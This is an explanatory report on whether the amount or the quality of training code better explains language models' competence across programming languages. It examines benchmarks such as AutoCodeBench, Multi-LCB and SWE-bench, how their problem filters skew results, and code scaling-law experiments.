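# Corpus quality and corpus size: which makes language models better at a programming language

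## What corpus size, corpus quality and competence mean here

Language models write some programming languages much better than others. The usual explanation is that programmers have published a great deal of Python and very little OCaml, so models see more Python in training. A rival explanation is that the quality of the code matters, and that a model trained on a small body of clean, correct, well-documented programs can beat one trained on a much larger body of unfiltered code. Researchers have tested both explanations, and their answers depend a good deal on what they mean by "size", "quality" and "better".

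### How a model learns to write code

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short pieces of words or code. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text called the corpus, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions. For code, most of that text comes from public repositories, which are project folders that programmers publish on sites such as GitHub.

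*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI built the corpus for Codex, an early model whose descendants powered the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. In May 2020, OpenAI collected 179 GB of distinct Python files from 54 million repositories. It removed files that a program had probably generated, files with very long lines, and files with few letters or digits, which left 159 GB. These filters are crude. A line of more than a thousand characters usually means that a file holds data rather than a program, but no filter checked whether the remaining programs ran or were worth imitating.

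Model builders now usually train in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, on a mixed corpus of code, documentation and ordinary prose. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 114 papers on training data and generated code in *Bridging Generation and Training*, describe the usual second stage as instruction tuning (on curated examples of requests and good answers) or reinforcement learning from human preferences. The line between pretraining and fine-tuning is not always clear. Chen and colleagues called their 159 GB stage fine-tuning because they started from GPT-3, a general text model. Starting from GPT-3 made training faster but did not improve the final result.

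"Corpus size" can mean the amount of distinct code or the total amount a model reads in training, which is larger if the model reads the same code more than once. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on 3.3 to 4.3 trillion tokens, in up to five passes over a little over 900 billion distinct tokens. Here, size means the amount of distinct code, except where an experiment measured it differently.

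### How uneven the supply is

*A Taxonomy of Programming Languages for Code Generation* (Raihan, Newman and Zampieri, 2026) sorts 646 languages into four tiers by how much code each has in seven public corpora. Twelve languages account for 74.6% of the total, while the 463 with the least code together account for 1.0%.

| Tier | Files per language (about) | Languages | Share of languages | Share of code, by files | Examples |
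|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | over 10 million | 12 | 1.9% | 74.6% | Java, Python, C++ |
| Medium | 1 to 10 million | 49 | 7.6% | 19.0% | Go, SQL, Rust |
| Low | 100,000 to 1 million | 122 | 18.9% | 5.5% | OCaml, Julia, Prolog |
| Scarce | under 100,000 | 463 | 71.7% | 1.0% | Ada, COBOL, Awk |

The table gives files, whereas Raihan and colleagues present their figures as tokens and put the total at 7.63 trillion. That total cannot be right, because the three corpora for which they list a token count add up to about 2.1 trillion before removing overlap, and the other four are too small to make up the difference. Their full list of languages shows that every token figure is the file count multiplied by 10,000. But an average Ruby file in The Stack v2, one of the seven corpora, is under two kilobytes, which is too short to contain 10,000 tokens. So the percentages are shares of files, and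 the token counts are best ignored. A sounder total comes from Hugging Face, the company that hosts much of the world's open training data, which puts the filtered version of its 2026 successor corpus at roughly 4.9 trillion tokens in 713 languages.

Python's share also needs correcting. Raihan and colleagues rank Python first, with 20.2% of all code, but their file counts match those that Lozhkov and colleagues published for The Stack v2, except that Python's and Java's are swapped. Java has 154 million files. Python has 57 million, about 7.5% of the total, which puts it third behind Java and JavaScript.

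None of this disturbs the general picture, which is of a very steep slope. OCaml, a functional language that appears in many of the experiments on scarce languages, ranks 104th with some 364,000 files, or one for every 156 in Python. Elixir ranks 69th with about 880,000. Gleam, a young language, has 1,678. (The bottom tier does look more crowded than it is, because the list counts file types such as robots.txt and "Python traceback" as languages.)

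A language's share of public code can also differ from its share of a given model's training data. The unfiltered count has 548 GB of Java and 233 GB of Python, but in the data Lozhkov and colleagues used to train their largest model, the two were nearly equal, at 200 GB and 192 GB. Most developers of commercial models publish neither the unfiltered figure nor the training figure, so explanations of a commercial model's scores based on corpus size are usually guesses from public code.

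### How researchers score competence

Comparing a program with a reference solution is a poor way to grade it, because a correct function can be written in many ways. Chen and colleagues tested this with BLEU, a score for how much wording two texts share. The scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped, so a rise in BLEU need not mean more working code.

Chen and colleagues ran the programs instead. HumanEval, the test set they released, has 164 Python problems. Each has a function's name and arguments, an English description, and an average of 7.7 unit tests that the model does not see. A program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to most public exercises, and reproducing a solution from the training data is little evidence of competence.

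A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so a single try per problem gives a noisy score. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs written for a task passes every test. To estimate it, the researcher has the model write n programs for a problem (Chen and colleagues used 200), counts the number c that pass, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

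where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that k programs drawn at random from the n are all failures. The final score is the average over all problems. If 20 of 200 programs pass, pass@1 is simply 20/200, or 10%, and pass@10 is about 66%. The tempting shortcut of computing 1 − 0.9¹⁰ gives 65%, and on average it comes out too low.

The score depends heavily on k. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Pass@100 reflects everyday use only if someone can pick the working program out of the hundred. A programmer using an assistant has no hidden tests to pick with, so pass@1 is the better guide.

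Passing the tests also doesn't prove that a program is correct. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to HumanEval, which cut pass@1 by up to 19.3% and pass@100 by up to 28.9%. Some programs had counted as correct only because the original tests tried so few inputs.

*MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) extended HumanEval and MBPP, a similar benchmark, from Python to 18 other languages. For each language, a small translator program, typically a couple of hundred lines long, converts the function's signature, the tests, the English description, and the types where the language requires them. The description needs translating because a Python "list" is an "array" in JavaScript and a "vector" in Rust. The method takes little work because the translator doesn't have to convert the body of the function, which the model must write. MultiPL-E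 leaves out three of HumanEval's 164 problems for every language, and up to five more for languages whose type systems cannot express them.

The result is the same set of problems in 19 languages, which is about as fair a comparison as anyone has built, though the problems came from Python and rely on its data types. Small choices in the translation also change the scores. When Cassano and colleagues left out the lines that name a Perl function's arguments, Codex's score fell by eight percentage points. Switching to multi-line comments raised its score by 1.9 points in Racket and lowered it by 3.1 in PHP. A gap of three or four points between two languages may therefore come from the test rather than the model.

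HumanEval has long been too easy for the strongest models. Researchers who study corpora still use it because they train small models, often many of them, and its scores still distinguish better small models from worse ones.

### What "quality" can mean

A corpus can be good or bad in several largely unrelated ways, and studies of "data quality" often cover one without mentioning the others.

If ten thousand repositories contain the same sorting function, a model may be trained on it ten thousand times, however well it is written. He et al. therefore treat redundancy as a property of the whole corpus, separate from the faults of individual files. They also treat an uneven mix of languages as a quality problem, and it is the one that most papers in their review address. This complicates the comparison of size with quality, because their definition counts a shortage of OCaml code as poor quality,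 whereas this report counts it as a matter of size.

Correctness is a property of each file, namely whether the program compiles and does what it should. This can change over time. He and colleagues give the example of urllib2, a Python 2 module for fetching web pages that Python 3 removed. A file that uses it may have been correct when it was written, but a model that learns from the file today will write code that fails.

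In other studies, quality means that the code is readable and documented, with sensible names, comments that explain the purpose, and no unexplained constants or needless nesting. A program can run perfectly without any of this. Documentation might help a model for a reason unrelated to style, since a commented function pairs an English description with code, and HumanEval tests whether a model can write code from an English description.

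Quality can also mean closeness to the test, though researchers rarely say so. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Codex on standalone functions with correct implementations, and its single-attempt score on HumanEval rose from 28.8% to 37.7%. The new data was cleaner than the average GitHub file, but it was also much more like HumanEval, which consists entirely of standalone functions. Either or both could explain the gain, and the same uncertainty applies to many later results with filtered or synthetic data. In the extreme case, the corpus contains the test problems themselves, which researchers call contamination.

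Finally, code can be idiomatic, meaning written the way experienced users of the language write it. Somebody who learned Python first can write OCaml that compiles and passes its tests but still reads like Python. Cassano and colleagues faced a similar problem when they built their translator for R. R's lists seem like the natural counterpart of Python's lists, but R programmers mostly use vectors, so the translator produces vectors wherever it can, to match the R that models have seen in training.

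Hidden tests detect only incorrect code, so a filter that made a model's programs far more readable could leave pass@1 unchanged. A few evaluations go further. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) looked at whether homework solutions were concise as well as correct. Ten models reached the level of mastery on 52.6% of the problems on average, and GPT-4o, one of the best, on 69.8%. Most research on corpora has no such measure, which limits its use to anyone who cares about good practice as well as working programs.

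### Four differences at once

When a model scores higher in one programming language than in another, the two languages differ in four ways at once: the amount of code in the corpus, the quality of that code, the design of the language, and how much the model can carry over from related languages.

Corpus size certainly affects how well a model handles a programming language. All three models that Cassano and colleagues tested did best on the most common languages. But Lua, with 0.2% of GitHub activity, came ninth among the 19 languages for Codex, ahead of several far more popular ones. Something besides volume must be helping Lua, but we can't tell what from the scores alone.

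Design is the hardest of the four to pin down. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) found that Rust, which has explicit types and rigid syntax, could be learned with smaller models and less data than Python. It also estimated the loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen) that would remain with unlimited computing power, which was lowest for C# and highest for Python. Yet Python is among the languages models write best. Cassano and colleagues found no strong link between how well Codex predicted code in a language and how often its programs passed tests, though this evidence is weak because the prediction scores probably came from an older Codex. They also found no overall advantage for languages with type annotations. Apparently, models don't necessarily solve problems better in a language whose code is easier to predict.

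Transfer is improvement in one language that comes from training on another. TypeScript, which is JavaScript with types added, provides an example. Cassano and colleagues tested CodeGen, a model whose final training stage covered JavaScript and five other languages, but not TypeScript. On the translated MBPP problems, it did almost as well in TypeScript as in JavaScript. It had quite possibly seen a little TypeScript in the general GitHub code used earlier in its training, but hardly enough to explain the result without help from JavaScript.

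Studies that compare finished models still tend to blame scarce training data. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) found that even GPT-5 did worse in Haskell and OCaml than in Scala and Java, and that models often wrote functional-language code that did not compile. It suggested a shortage of training data as the likely cause. That may be right, but the Haskell and OCaml compilers are also strict. They reject mistakes that a looser language would allow to run and perhaps pass the tests, so we would expect much the same pattern from the languages' design.

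*IndustryCode* (2026) similarly attributes weak results in Stata and MATLAB both to a lack of public code and to specialised commands that the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, probably breaks into meaningless fragments. Scarcity is plausible for Stata, which ranks 171st in the taxonomy, but less so for MATLAB, which ranks 24th, above Rust. However, some files counted as MATLAB may be mislabelled, since MATLAB and Objective-C use the same file extension.

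To separate the four factors, a researcher has to train models, not just rank them, changing the corpus while keeping the architecture, the number of training tokens and the tests the same. Each case below varies one or two of the factors and keeps the others as constant as the researchers could manage.

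## Cross-language benchmarks: why Elixir seemed to beat Python

Chou, Liu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent tested dozens of models on programming problems in 20 languages for *AutoCodeBench* (2026). Most of the models did better in Elixir, a functional language that companies use mostly for web services and messaging, than in any other language, and Python came near the bottom. GitHub holds about 65 Python files for every Elixir file, so Python would have beaten Elixir easily if the amount of code in the corpus determined how well a model writes a language.

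AutoCodeBench uses different problems for each language, and the gap between Elixir and Python depends heavily on how those problems were selected. Elixir's higher score is therefore not strong evidence that corpus quality matters more than corpus size, though some programmers interpreted it that way.

### How Tencent built the benchmark

Chou and colleagues wanted hard problems in many languages without paying people to write them, so they had language models write the problems and used a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, to check the results. They began with snippets of real GitHub code from an educational selection of The Stack v2. DeepSeek-V3, a general model, rewrote each snippet as a self-contained solution and proposed test inputs. The sandbox ran the solution on those inputs and recorded the outputs, which became the expected answers. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote the problem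 description from the solution and the tests.

Working backwards ensures that every problem has at least one working solution, and no model has to guess the right answer to a hard test. But DeepSeek-V3 sometimes left out a detail that the tests rely on, such as a class name. A model can't pass those tests unless it happens to use the same name.

This procedure supplied problems in Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Go and Shell. Chou and colleagues thought the raw material for the other 14 languages was too limited, so they had a model translate leftover problems from one of these six. Problems in Elixir, Ruby, R, Julia, Racket and Swift were translated from Python; those in C#, Kotlin, Scala and Dart from Java; those in PHP and TypeScript from JavaScript; those in Rust from C++; and those in Perl from Shell. Because they were translated from leftovers, the 198 Elixir problems are not the same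 as the 196 Python problems, although all of them started out in Python.

The researchers then cut the pool down. To remove easy problems, they had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a coding model of moderate ability, try each problem ten times, and they discarded any problem it solved every time. In Python, this removed 25.1% of the problems. Next, a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, compared each description with its tests, and the researchers dropped the pairs that did not match. Finally, they sampled across subject categories to keep the set varied. That left 3,920 problems, between 184 and 200 per language, with an average of 9.6 tests each. (The same pipeline also produced a training set, AutoCodeInstruct.)

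Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest average of any model, at 55.4%. It scored 86.9% in Elixir, 78.4% in C#, 74.5% in Kotlin and 73.0% in Racket, but 42.3% in Python, 39.2% in Rust and 31.2% in PHP. Of the Elixir problems, 97.5% were solved by at least one model, compared with 65.3% of the Python problems and 53.8% of the PHP ones.

The amount of public code doesn't explain this order. Racket, a small language with roots in teaching and research, ranks next to C#, one of the most widely used languages. Python and PHP both did badly despite having enormous amounts of public code.

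### The argument that Elixir and Go make better training data

José Valim, who created Elixir, offered an explanation in *Why Elixir is the best language for AI*, published by his company Dashbit in February 2026. He begins with immutability, which means that a value can't change once a program has created it. His example is a program that looks up a project's manager and then updates the project's version number. In a typical object-oriented language, the update might also replace the manager, and a reader would have to open the update code to find out. An Elixir function must return whatever it changes, so the line that calls it shows what has changed. A model writing the next line therefore needs to see less of the surrounding program.

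He also points to documentation. Elixir keeps function documentation separate from code comments, and a project's test suite can run the documentation's examples. This tends to catch examples that no longer work, so the ones in a model's corpus are more likely to be correct.

Valim also stresses stability. Elixir 1.0 came out in 2014, and twelve years later the language is still on version 1. So is its main web framework, Phoenix, which dates from the same year. A tutorial from 2015 should still work, and a model that learns from it should still write working code. Python files that use urllib2 can teach a model code that fails, because Python 3 removed that module.

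The rest of Valim's article praises Elixir's compiler warnings and its tools for inspecting a running program, which help a coding agent that can run code and try again. He concedes that for this part "we don't have the receipts".

Google has made a similar claim for its own language, Go. In *Why Go is an Ideal Language for AI-Assisted Software Engineering*, Balahan and Seroter (2026) point out that nearly all Go programmers use the same formatter, gofmt, and that the language offers few ways to express the same idea, so code from different programmers looks much alike. They argue that this uniformity gives models cleaner training data and helps them produce correct, idiomatic Go in fewer attempts. Go's compatibility promise also means that code from the first release still compiles.

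These ideas are sensible, and some may be true. Valim's points about documentation and stability, and the point about uniform Go, concern corpus quality, while immutability has more to do with language design. But none of the three writers compares models trained on code that has these properties with models trained on code that lacks them. All three also have an interest in the answer: Valim created Elixir, Balahan manages Go as a product, and Seroter promotes Google's cloud services.

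The arguments also explain less than they seem to. Python's standard library has had a tool for running documentation examples as tests for more than twenty years, so any advantage for Elixir would have to come from how many programmers use such a tool. Go has the uniformity that Google describes, but Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 44.0% in Go on AutoCodeBench, less than two points above its Python score. That does not refute the claim about idiomatic code, which AutoCodeBench does not measure. PHP's last place would be easy to explain the same way, since its public code has long had a bad reputation. With 20 languages, it's not hard to find a property that fits the top of the list and another that fits the bottom.

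### What the difficulty filter did to the scores

Chou and colleagues attribute Elixir's apparent lead to how they filtered the problems. They discarded problems that a filter model solved ten times out of ten. That model is poor at scarce languages, so it seldom did this even on easy problems, and many problems that a top model finds trivial stayed in the set. The filter model was more reliable in popular languages, so they removed the easy problems there.

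An invented example shows how this can create a gap between languages even when a model is equally good at both. Suppose each language has 100 problems, 40 easy and 60 hard. A strong model solves all the easy ones and half of the hard ones in both languages, so it scores (40 + 30) / 100, or 70%, in each. Now suppose the filter model solves 25 of the easy problems ten times out of ten in the popular language, and none that reliably in the scarce one. The researchers discard those 25 problems from the popular set, which leaves 15 easy and 60 hard. The strong model solves 15 + 30 = 45 of the remaining 75, or 60%. Its score in the scarce language is still 70%, so it looks ten points better in the language with less training data.

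Removing only the problems that the filter model solves in all ten attempts also magnifies small differences in its reliability between languages. If each attempt at an easy problem succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the filter removes roughly 24 of the 40 easy problems. If each attempt succeeds 70% of the time, the probability is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, and the filter removes only about one.

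We can estimate how much of the real gap comes from the filter using data that Chou and colleagues collected to see whether their pipeline favoured DeepSeek's models. They followed 3,600 problems in the six source languages through each stage and scored five models along the way. Removing the easy problems cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 51.4% to 31.6%, and that of OpenAI's o3 from 46.4% to 28.1%. All five models lost 18 to 23 points, and the later check for mismatched tests restored 5 to 8 of them.

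So the filter lowered scores in popular languages by about 20 points. On the finished benchmark, o3 scored 80.8% in Elixir and 40.8% in Python, a gap of 40 points. Even if the filter had removed nothing from the Elixir set, it would explain only about half of that gap. Claude Opus 4.1's gap was nearly 45 points, so the filter probably explains a smaller share of it.

The languages were tested on different problems, which could account for much of the rest. Translation probably also selects for simple problems, since a model has to turn the solution and the tests into working Elixir, which is easier when the original is short and doesn't rely on anything specific to Python. And if the "leftover" Python problems included ones that the filter had rejected for being too easy in Python, the Elixir set would have started out easier.

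Faulty problems may also have contributed. Human annotators, working with a model's notes, checked problems in the six source languages and judged 87.6% of them sound, with Python lowest at 83.5%. Faulty problems reduce the highest achievable score, so Python's maximum was somewhat lower than that of the other source languages. The annotators did not check the translated languages, including Elixir, so we don't know whether Elixir's problems were more or less sound. When DeepSeek-V3.2 reviewed all 1,745 problems that Claude Opus 4.1 had failed, it attributed 538 of the failures to the description or the tests.

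A real advantage for Elixir could explain any remaining gap. A smaller edition of the benchmark, AutoCodeBench-Lite, seems at first to offer a way to settle this. Chou and colleagues made it by discarding problems that fewer than two models had solved, then choosing from the rest those that the fewest models had solved. It includes 61 of the 198 Elixir problems and 65 of the 196 Python problems.

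On this version, GPT-5's lead in Elixir over Python fell from 40 points to 6. Claude Opus 4.1's lead fell from 45 to 17, and its best language became C#. Grok-4, which had scored 36 points higher in Elixir, did slightly better in Python.

The Lite results show that the ranking of languages can change completely with the rule for selecting problems, which is a good reason not to base a theory of training data on that ranking. They don't show that Elixir's advantage was an illusion. If models really were better at Elixir, they would solve more Elixir problems, and a rule that favours problems few models can solve would remove many of those problems, so the gap would shrink whether or not the advantage was real.

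### The same problem in every language

A fairer design sets identical tasks in every language, as MultiPL-E does. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to harder problems, starting from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems with recorded release dates. The dates let testers limit a test to problems released after a model's training ended.

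Contest problems are convenient because a solution only has to read text input and print an answer, so the tests don't depend on the language. Some problems, from the site LeetCode, asked for a Python function instead, so Ivanova and colleagues wrote a converter that turns the function's arguments into plain text input. They inspected about 500 tasks by hand and found none in which a feature of one language caused trouble.

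They then tested 24 openly available models in 12 languages, ten times each, on problems from February to May 2025. Python came first, with an average of 48.2%. Java and C++ followed at about 44%, and most of the others fell between 33% and 39%. Scala was last, below 29%.

The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B appears in both AutoCodeBench and Multi-LCB, which allows a direct comparison. The table gives its pass@1 scores in percent.

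| Language | AutoCodeBench (different problems in each language) | Multi-LCB (same problems in every language) |
|---|---|---|
| C# | 71.9 | 66.5 |
| Kotlin | 58.0 | 67.7 |
| Ruby | 55.0 | 49.4 |
| Java | 48.4 | 73.9 |
| TypeScript | 44.2 | 62.5 |
| C++ | 41.9 | 75.8 |
| Scala | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| Go | 39.8 | 56.7 |
| JavaScript | 39.7 | 67.0 |
| Python | 37.8 | 74.0 |
| Rust | 35.7 | 47.7 |
| PHP | 29.1 | 69.0 |

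The two benchmarks differ in difficulty, so only the order within each column means much. Python goes from tenth to second and PHP from last to fourth, while C# drops from first to seventh. PHP's low rank on AutoCodeBench evidently had little to do with the quality of public PHP code, or the model would have struggled with PHP on the contest problems too. Elixir is not among the 12 languages.

Corpus size doesn't match this order well either. GitHub has more JavaScript files than Python files, but models averaged at least nine points lower in JavaScript. One likely reason is that people who enter programming contests write mostly C++, Java and Python, the three top-scoring languages, so the corpus contains far more contest solutions in them. The amount of code that resembles the test may matter more than the total amount.

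Ivanova and colleagues suspect that the cause is the later stages of training, especially the one that teaches models to reason at length before answering. Their clearest evidence comes from two models in Nvidia's Nemotron family that had no explicit training in multiple languages at that stage. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B solved 64.4% of the problems in Python, 44.2% in C++ and 2.8% in Rust. OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-1.1-32B solved 56.0% in Python and 1.1% in Rust. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an ordinary coding model of the same size, solved 27.5% in Python and 24.7% in Rust.

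Fine-tuning on a narrow range of data can apparently produce a huge gap between languages, whatever the pretraining corpus contained. This makes the scores of finished models an even poorer guide to the effect of public code.

The gaps between languages can be small. At its medium reasoning setting, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scored between 66% and 73% in ten of the 12 languages, including Python (71.1%), Rust (70.5%) and PHP (66.1%). Only C# (57.3%) and Scala (54.1%) scored clearly lower.

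The contest format has its own bias. A model may know how to solve a problem in Scala and still fail because it misreads the input, and Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two kinds of failure. Contest problems also don't use the libraries and frameworks that make up most ordinary programming. If Elixir's advantage lies in well-documented web code, a benchmark like Multi-LCB would miss it even if it included Elixir.

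Larger tasks can be identical across languages too. In 2026 a programmer had GPT-5.6 Sol, working as an agent inside OpenAI's Codex tool, write two programs in many languages. One was a decoder for zstd, a compression format. The agents received the published specification, had no internet access and did not see the tests. The other was a clone of Pandoc, which converts documents between formats. The agents could see one set of tests for it but were scored on another, hidden set.

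Programs in more popular languages tended to be correct more often and cost less to produce, though the correlation was weak to moderate. PHP did not do worse despite its poor reputation, and Elixir had no special advantage. Obscure languages generally did badly. The programmer guessed that AI companies build few training exercises for them, which would again put the cause in the later stages of training.

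One detail can make a language do badly on a task, as happened with Clojure, a functional language in the Lisp family. At medium effort, 36 of the 40 Clojure decoders failed some tests because they converted bytes with a function that rejects values from 128 to 255. At the highest effort setting, 5 of 40 did. Clojure did much better on the Pandoc task, where that conversion hardly comes up, so it would be wrong to conclude from the decoder results alone that models cannot write Clojure.

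These tests used two tasks and one model, and the setup was fragile. The programmer fixed more than a hundred faults in it, counting each language separately, and expected that more remained. At one point the Zig agents had a very old compiler, and the Haskell agents had instructions not to use a standard library for handling bytes. Either fault could easily have been mistaken for a weakness of the model in that language.

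### How large the gaps are on real projects in late 2026

Researchers now judge strong models mainly on repository tasks. The model receives a real project and a report of a bug or missing feature, and it must change the code so that hidden tests pass. These tasks are much closer to everyday work than contest puzzles, but researchers can't set the same task in every language, because each one comes from a project written in a particular language. Differences in task difficulty therefore affect comparisons between languages again.

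Python has done better than other languages in several such comparisons. In *SWE-rebench V2* (February 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 36.1% of 60 Python tasks and 15.0% of 60 Go tasks. Four other models also did better in Python, by 10 to 14 points. With only 60 tasks per language, the 95% confidence intervals are wide. Claude's run from 24% to 48% in Python and from 7% to 23% in Go. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (September 2026) has 1,963 tasks in eight languages, in which a model must write a test that reproduces a reported bug. Python was the only language in which every configuration beat its own overall average, and scores in C++ were particularly low.

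SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine languages, not including Python. The SWE-bench project maintains the benchmark, and in its first baseline, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43% of the tasks and did best in Rust. In *SWE-Trail* (November 2026), a coding agent solved 65.7% overall, with the following scores by language.

| Language | Tasks | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | 43 | 75.2 |
| Java | 43 | 72.9 |
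| PHP | 43 | 72.1 |
| JavaScript | 31 | 71.0 |
| C++ | 12 | 69.4 |
| C | 30 | 68.9 |
| Ruby | 44 | 64.4 |
| TypeScript | 12 | 61.1 |
| Go | 42 | 37.3 |

Eight of the nine languages score within 14 points of each other, and with so few tasks that spread could easily be chance. Go scores far lower, as it did in *SWE-rebench V2*. Google's argument about uniform training data doesn't predict this. More likely, the Go tasks are harder, perhaps because the Go projects in these collections are large, though nobody has shown this. PHP again does as well as Java.

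The agents in *SWE-Trail* learned from a collection of 300 solved tasks, but the languages in which they improved were not the ones the collection covered best. Only three of the tasks were in C, yet the gain over one of the baseline agents was largest in C, from 56.7% to 68.9%. On 30 tasks, that is a difference of fewer than four, so it is weak evidence of some transfer between languages.

The strongest models solve nearly all of SWE-bench Multilingual. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual*, a page that tracks published scores, lists Claude Opus 5 at 89.5% in July 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 96.6% in November. That is about ten failures in 300 tasks for Fable 5.2. Even if all ten were in Go, it would have solved about 76% of the Go tasks, twice the share that the agent in *SWE-Trail* solved. The leading models can therefore have only modest gaps between popular languages, at least on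 tasks of this difficulty.

Models still have more room to improve in languages with little training data. *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) contains 202 repository tasks in 13 languages that earlier collections had mostly neglected, including Elixir, Erlang, Haskell, OCaml, Kotlin and Swift. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 81.5% of them on the first attempt, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 78.4%. Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller model, solved 16.7%.

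Elixir averaged 50.4% here across the nine models tested, ahead of only F# (50.2%) and Clojure (48.1%). Erlang, which runs on the same underlying system as Elixir, was highest at 73.5%, followed by Haskell at 72.8%. The strongest models did better in Elixir. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 81.2%, slightly above its overall average, and Opus 5.5 scored 75.4%, slightly below its own.

Immutability does not predict how the languages rank either, since Haskell and Clojure both make values immutable by default but came out at opposite ends. Within this group, the amount of public code also fails to predict the ranking. Opus 5.5 scored 84.6% in OCaml and 69.2% in Swift, although Swift has far more code on GitHub.

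These rankings are as poor a basis for a theory as Tencent's. Each language has between 12 and 27 tasks, so a single task in OCaml is worth almost eight points. Dobrovolskii and colleagues also filtered tasks by difficulty. They had Qwen 3.8 27B try each task three times and removed the ones it solved every time, unless that would leave a language with fewer than 15 tasks. Languages with small pools could therefore keep some easy tasks. Elixir ended up with 23 tasks, so it cannot have benefited from this exception, but Erlang, which ended up with 12 after later checks, may have.

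Faulty tests can distort the scores even more than an uneven filter. Dobrovolskii and colleagues had a model judge 364 tasks in these scarce languages, which they had built with the earlier SWE-rebench V2 method, and it found faults in 328. In 300 tasks, the hidden tests required exact outputs or names that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution could fail. Model judges of this kind are strict. In a check of 65 tasks, a panel of three rejected 7 of the 14 that human engineers considered sound, but the engineers had themselves found faults in the other 51.

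Dobrovolskii and colleagues repaired the tests for 63 of the tasks without changing the descriptions, so they could regrade the programs that Opus 5.5 had already written. The share that passed rose from 29.1% to 67.2%. This 38-point rise is larger than the 33-point gap between Opus 5.5's best and worst languages in Longtail-SWE.

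## How much code a model needs: 117 training runs

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code: A More Data-Hungry Regime*, trained 117 models on different amounts of the same corpus to measure how corpus size affects loss. (The study of Rust and Python mentioned earlier has the same main title but is a different paper.) Luo and colleagues concluded that a model of a given size needs far more text to learn code than to learn prose, and that better code would help more than additional code. The first conclusion rests on measurements, but the second is an inference because all 117 models learned from the same corpus.

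### What a scaling law is

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the size of the model and the amount of text it reads in training. Researchers fit the formula to many small training runs, then use it to plan large runs that they can afford only once. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models at DeepMind:

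loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens the model reads. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training. The fit gives the constants E, A, B, a and b. The exponents a and b determine how quickly the two extra losses shrink as N and D grow.

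Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. The best split is where a 1% increase in parameters would lower the loss as much as a 1% increase in tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, which works out to about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this rule, usually called the Chinchilla law, by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters trained with the same amount of compute, on nearly every task.

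*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. It is not the amount of text a model needs, and developers often train a small model on many more tokens than that because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards.

The law also assumes an unlimited supply of new training text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) aims to remove this assumption, which fails for OCaml. At a generous estimate of 2,000 tokens each, OCaml's 364,000 public files would total about 730 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of 36 million parameters, far smaller than any coding model in common use.

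### The experiment

Luo and colleagues started from the public training corpus of OpenCoder, an open coding model. OpenCoder's developers had already filtered the corpus and removed duplicates. Luo and colleagues then removed the synthetic code and cut back languages with a lot of repetitive material, keeping only 5% of the HTML and half of the Java. This reduced the corpus from 1,217 billion tokens to 896 billion.

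They then trained nine sizes of model on each of 13 amounts of code, from 2 billion to 128 billion tokens. The smallest model had 0.2 billion parameters, and the largest had 3.18 billion according to the detailed list of runs, though the paper's summary gives 3.8 billion. They shuffled the corpus once and took every training set from the start of it, so the larger sets had the same mix of languages and the same quality as the smaller ones.

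They measured the loss on 6.3 million tokens of production code that experienced engineers had written for a company's internal codebase. None of it was public, so it was unlikely to be in the models' training data. The losses appear to be in bits per character, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each character.

Loss fell steadily with more parameters and with more tokens, with no sign of levelling off. Fitting the Chinchilla law to the 117 results gave

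loss = 0.2193 + 534.374/N^0.4853 + 76.0743/D^0.2983

with N and D entered as plain counts. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 64 billion tokens, the three parts are 0.2193, 0.0229 and 0.0455, which add up to 0.2877. Doubling the tokens to 128 billion shrinks the last part to 0.0370, so the loss falls by 0.0085. If the model then grows from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters, the middle part shrinks to 0.0164 and the loss falls by another 0.0065.

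Each of these steps doubles the cost of training, so at 64 tokens per parameter, extra tokens are a better use of money than extra parameters. At 128 the two are almost equal, since doubling the tokens again would lower the loss by 0.0069. According to this fit, the best ratio for a model with 1 billion parameters is about 125 tokens per parameter, six times the usual figure for prose.

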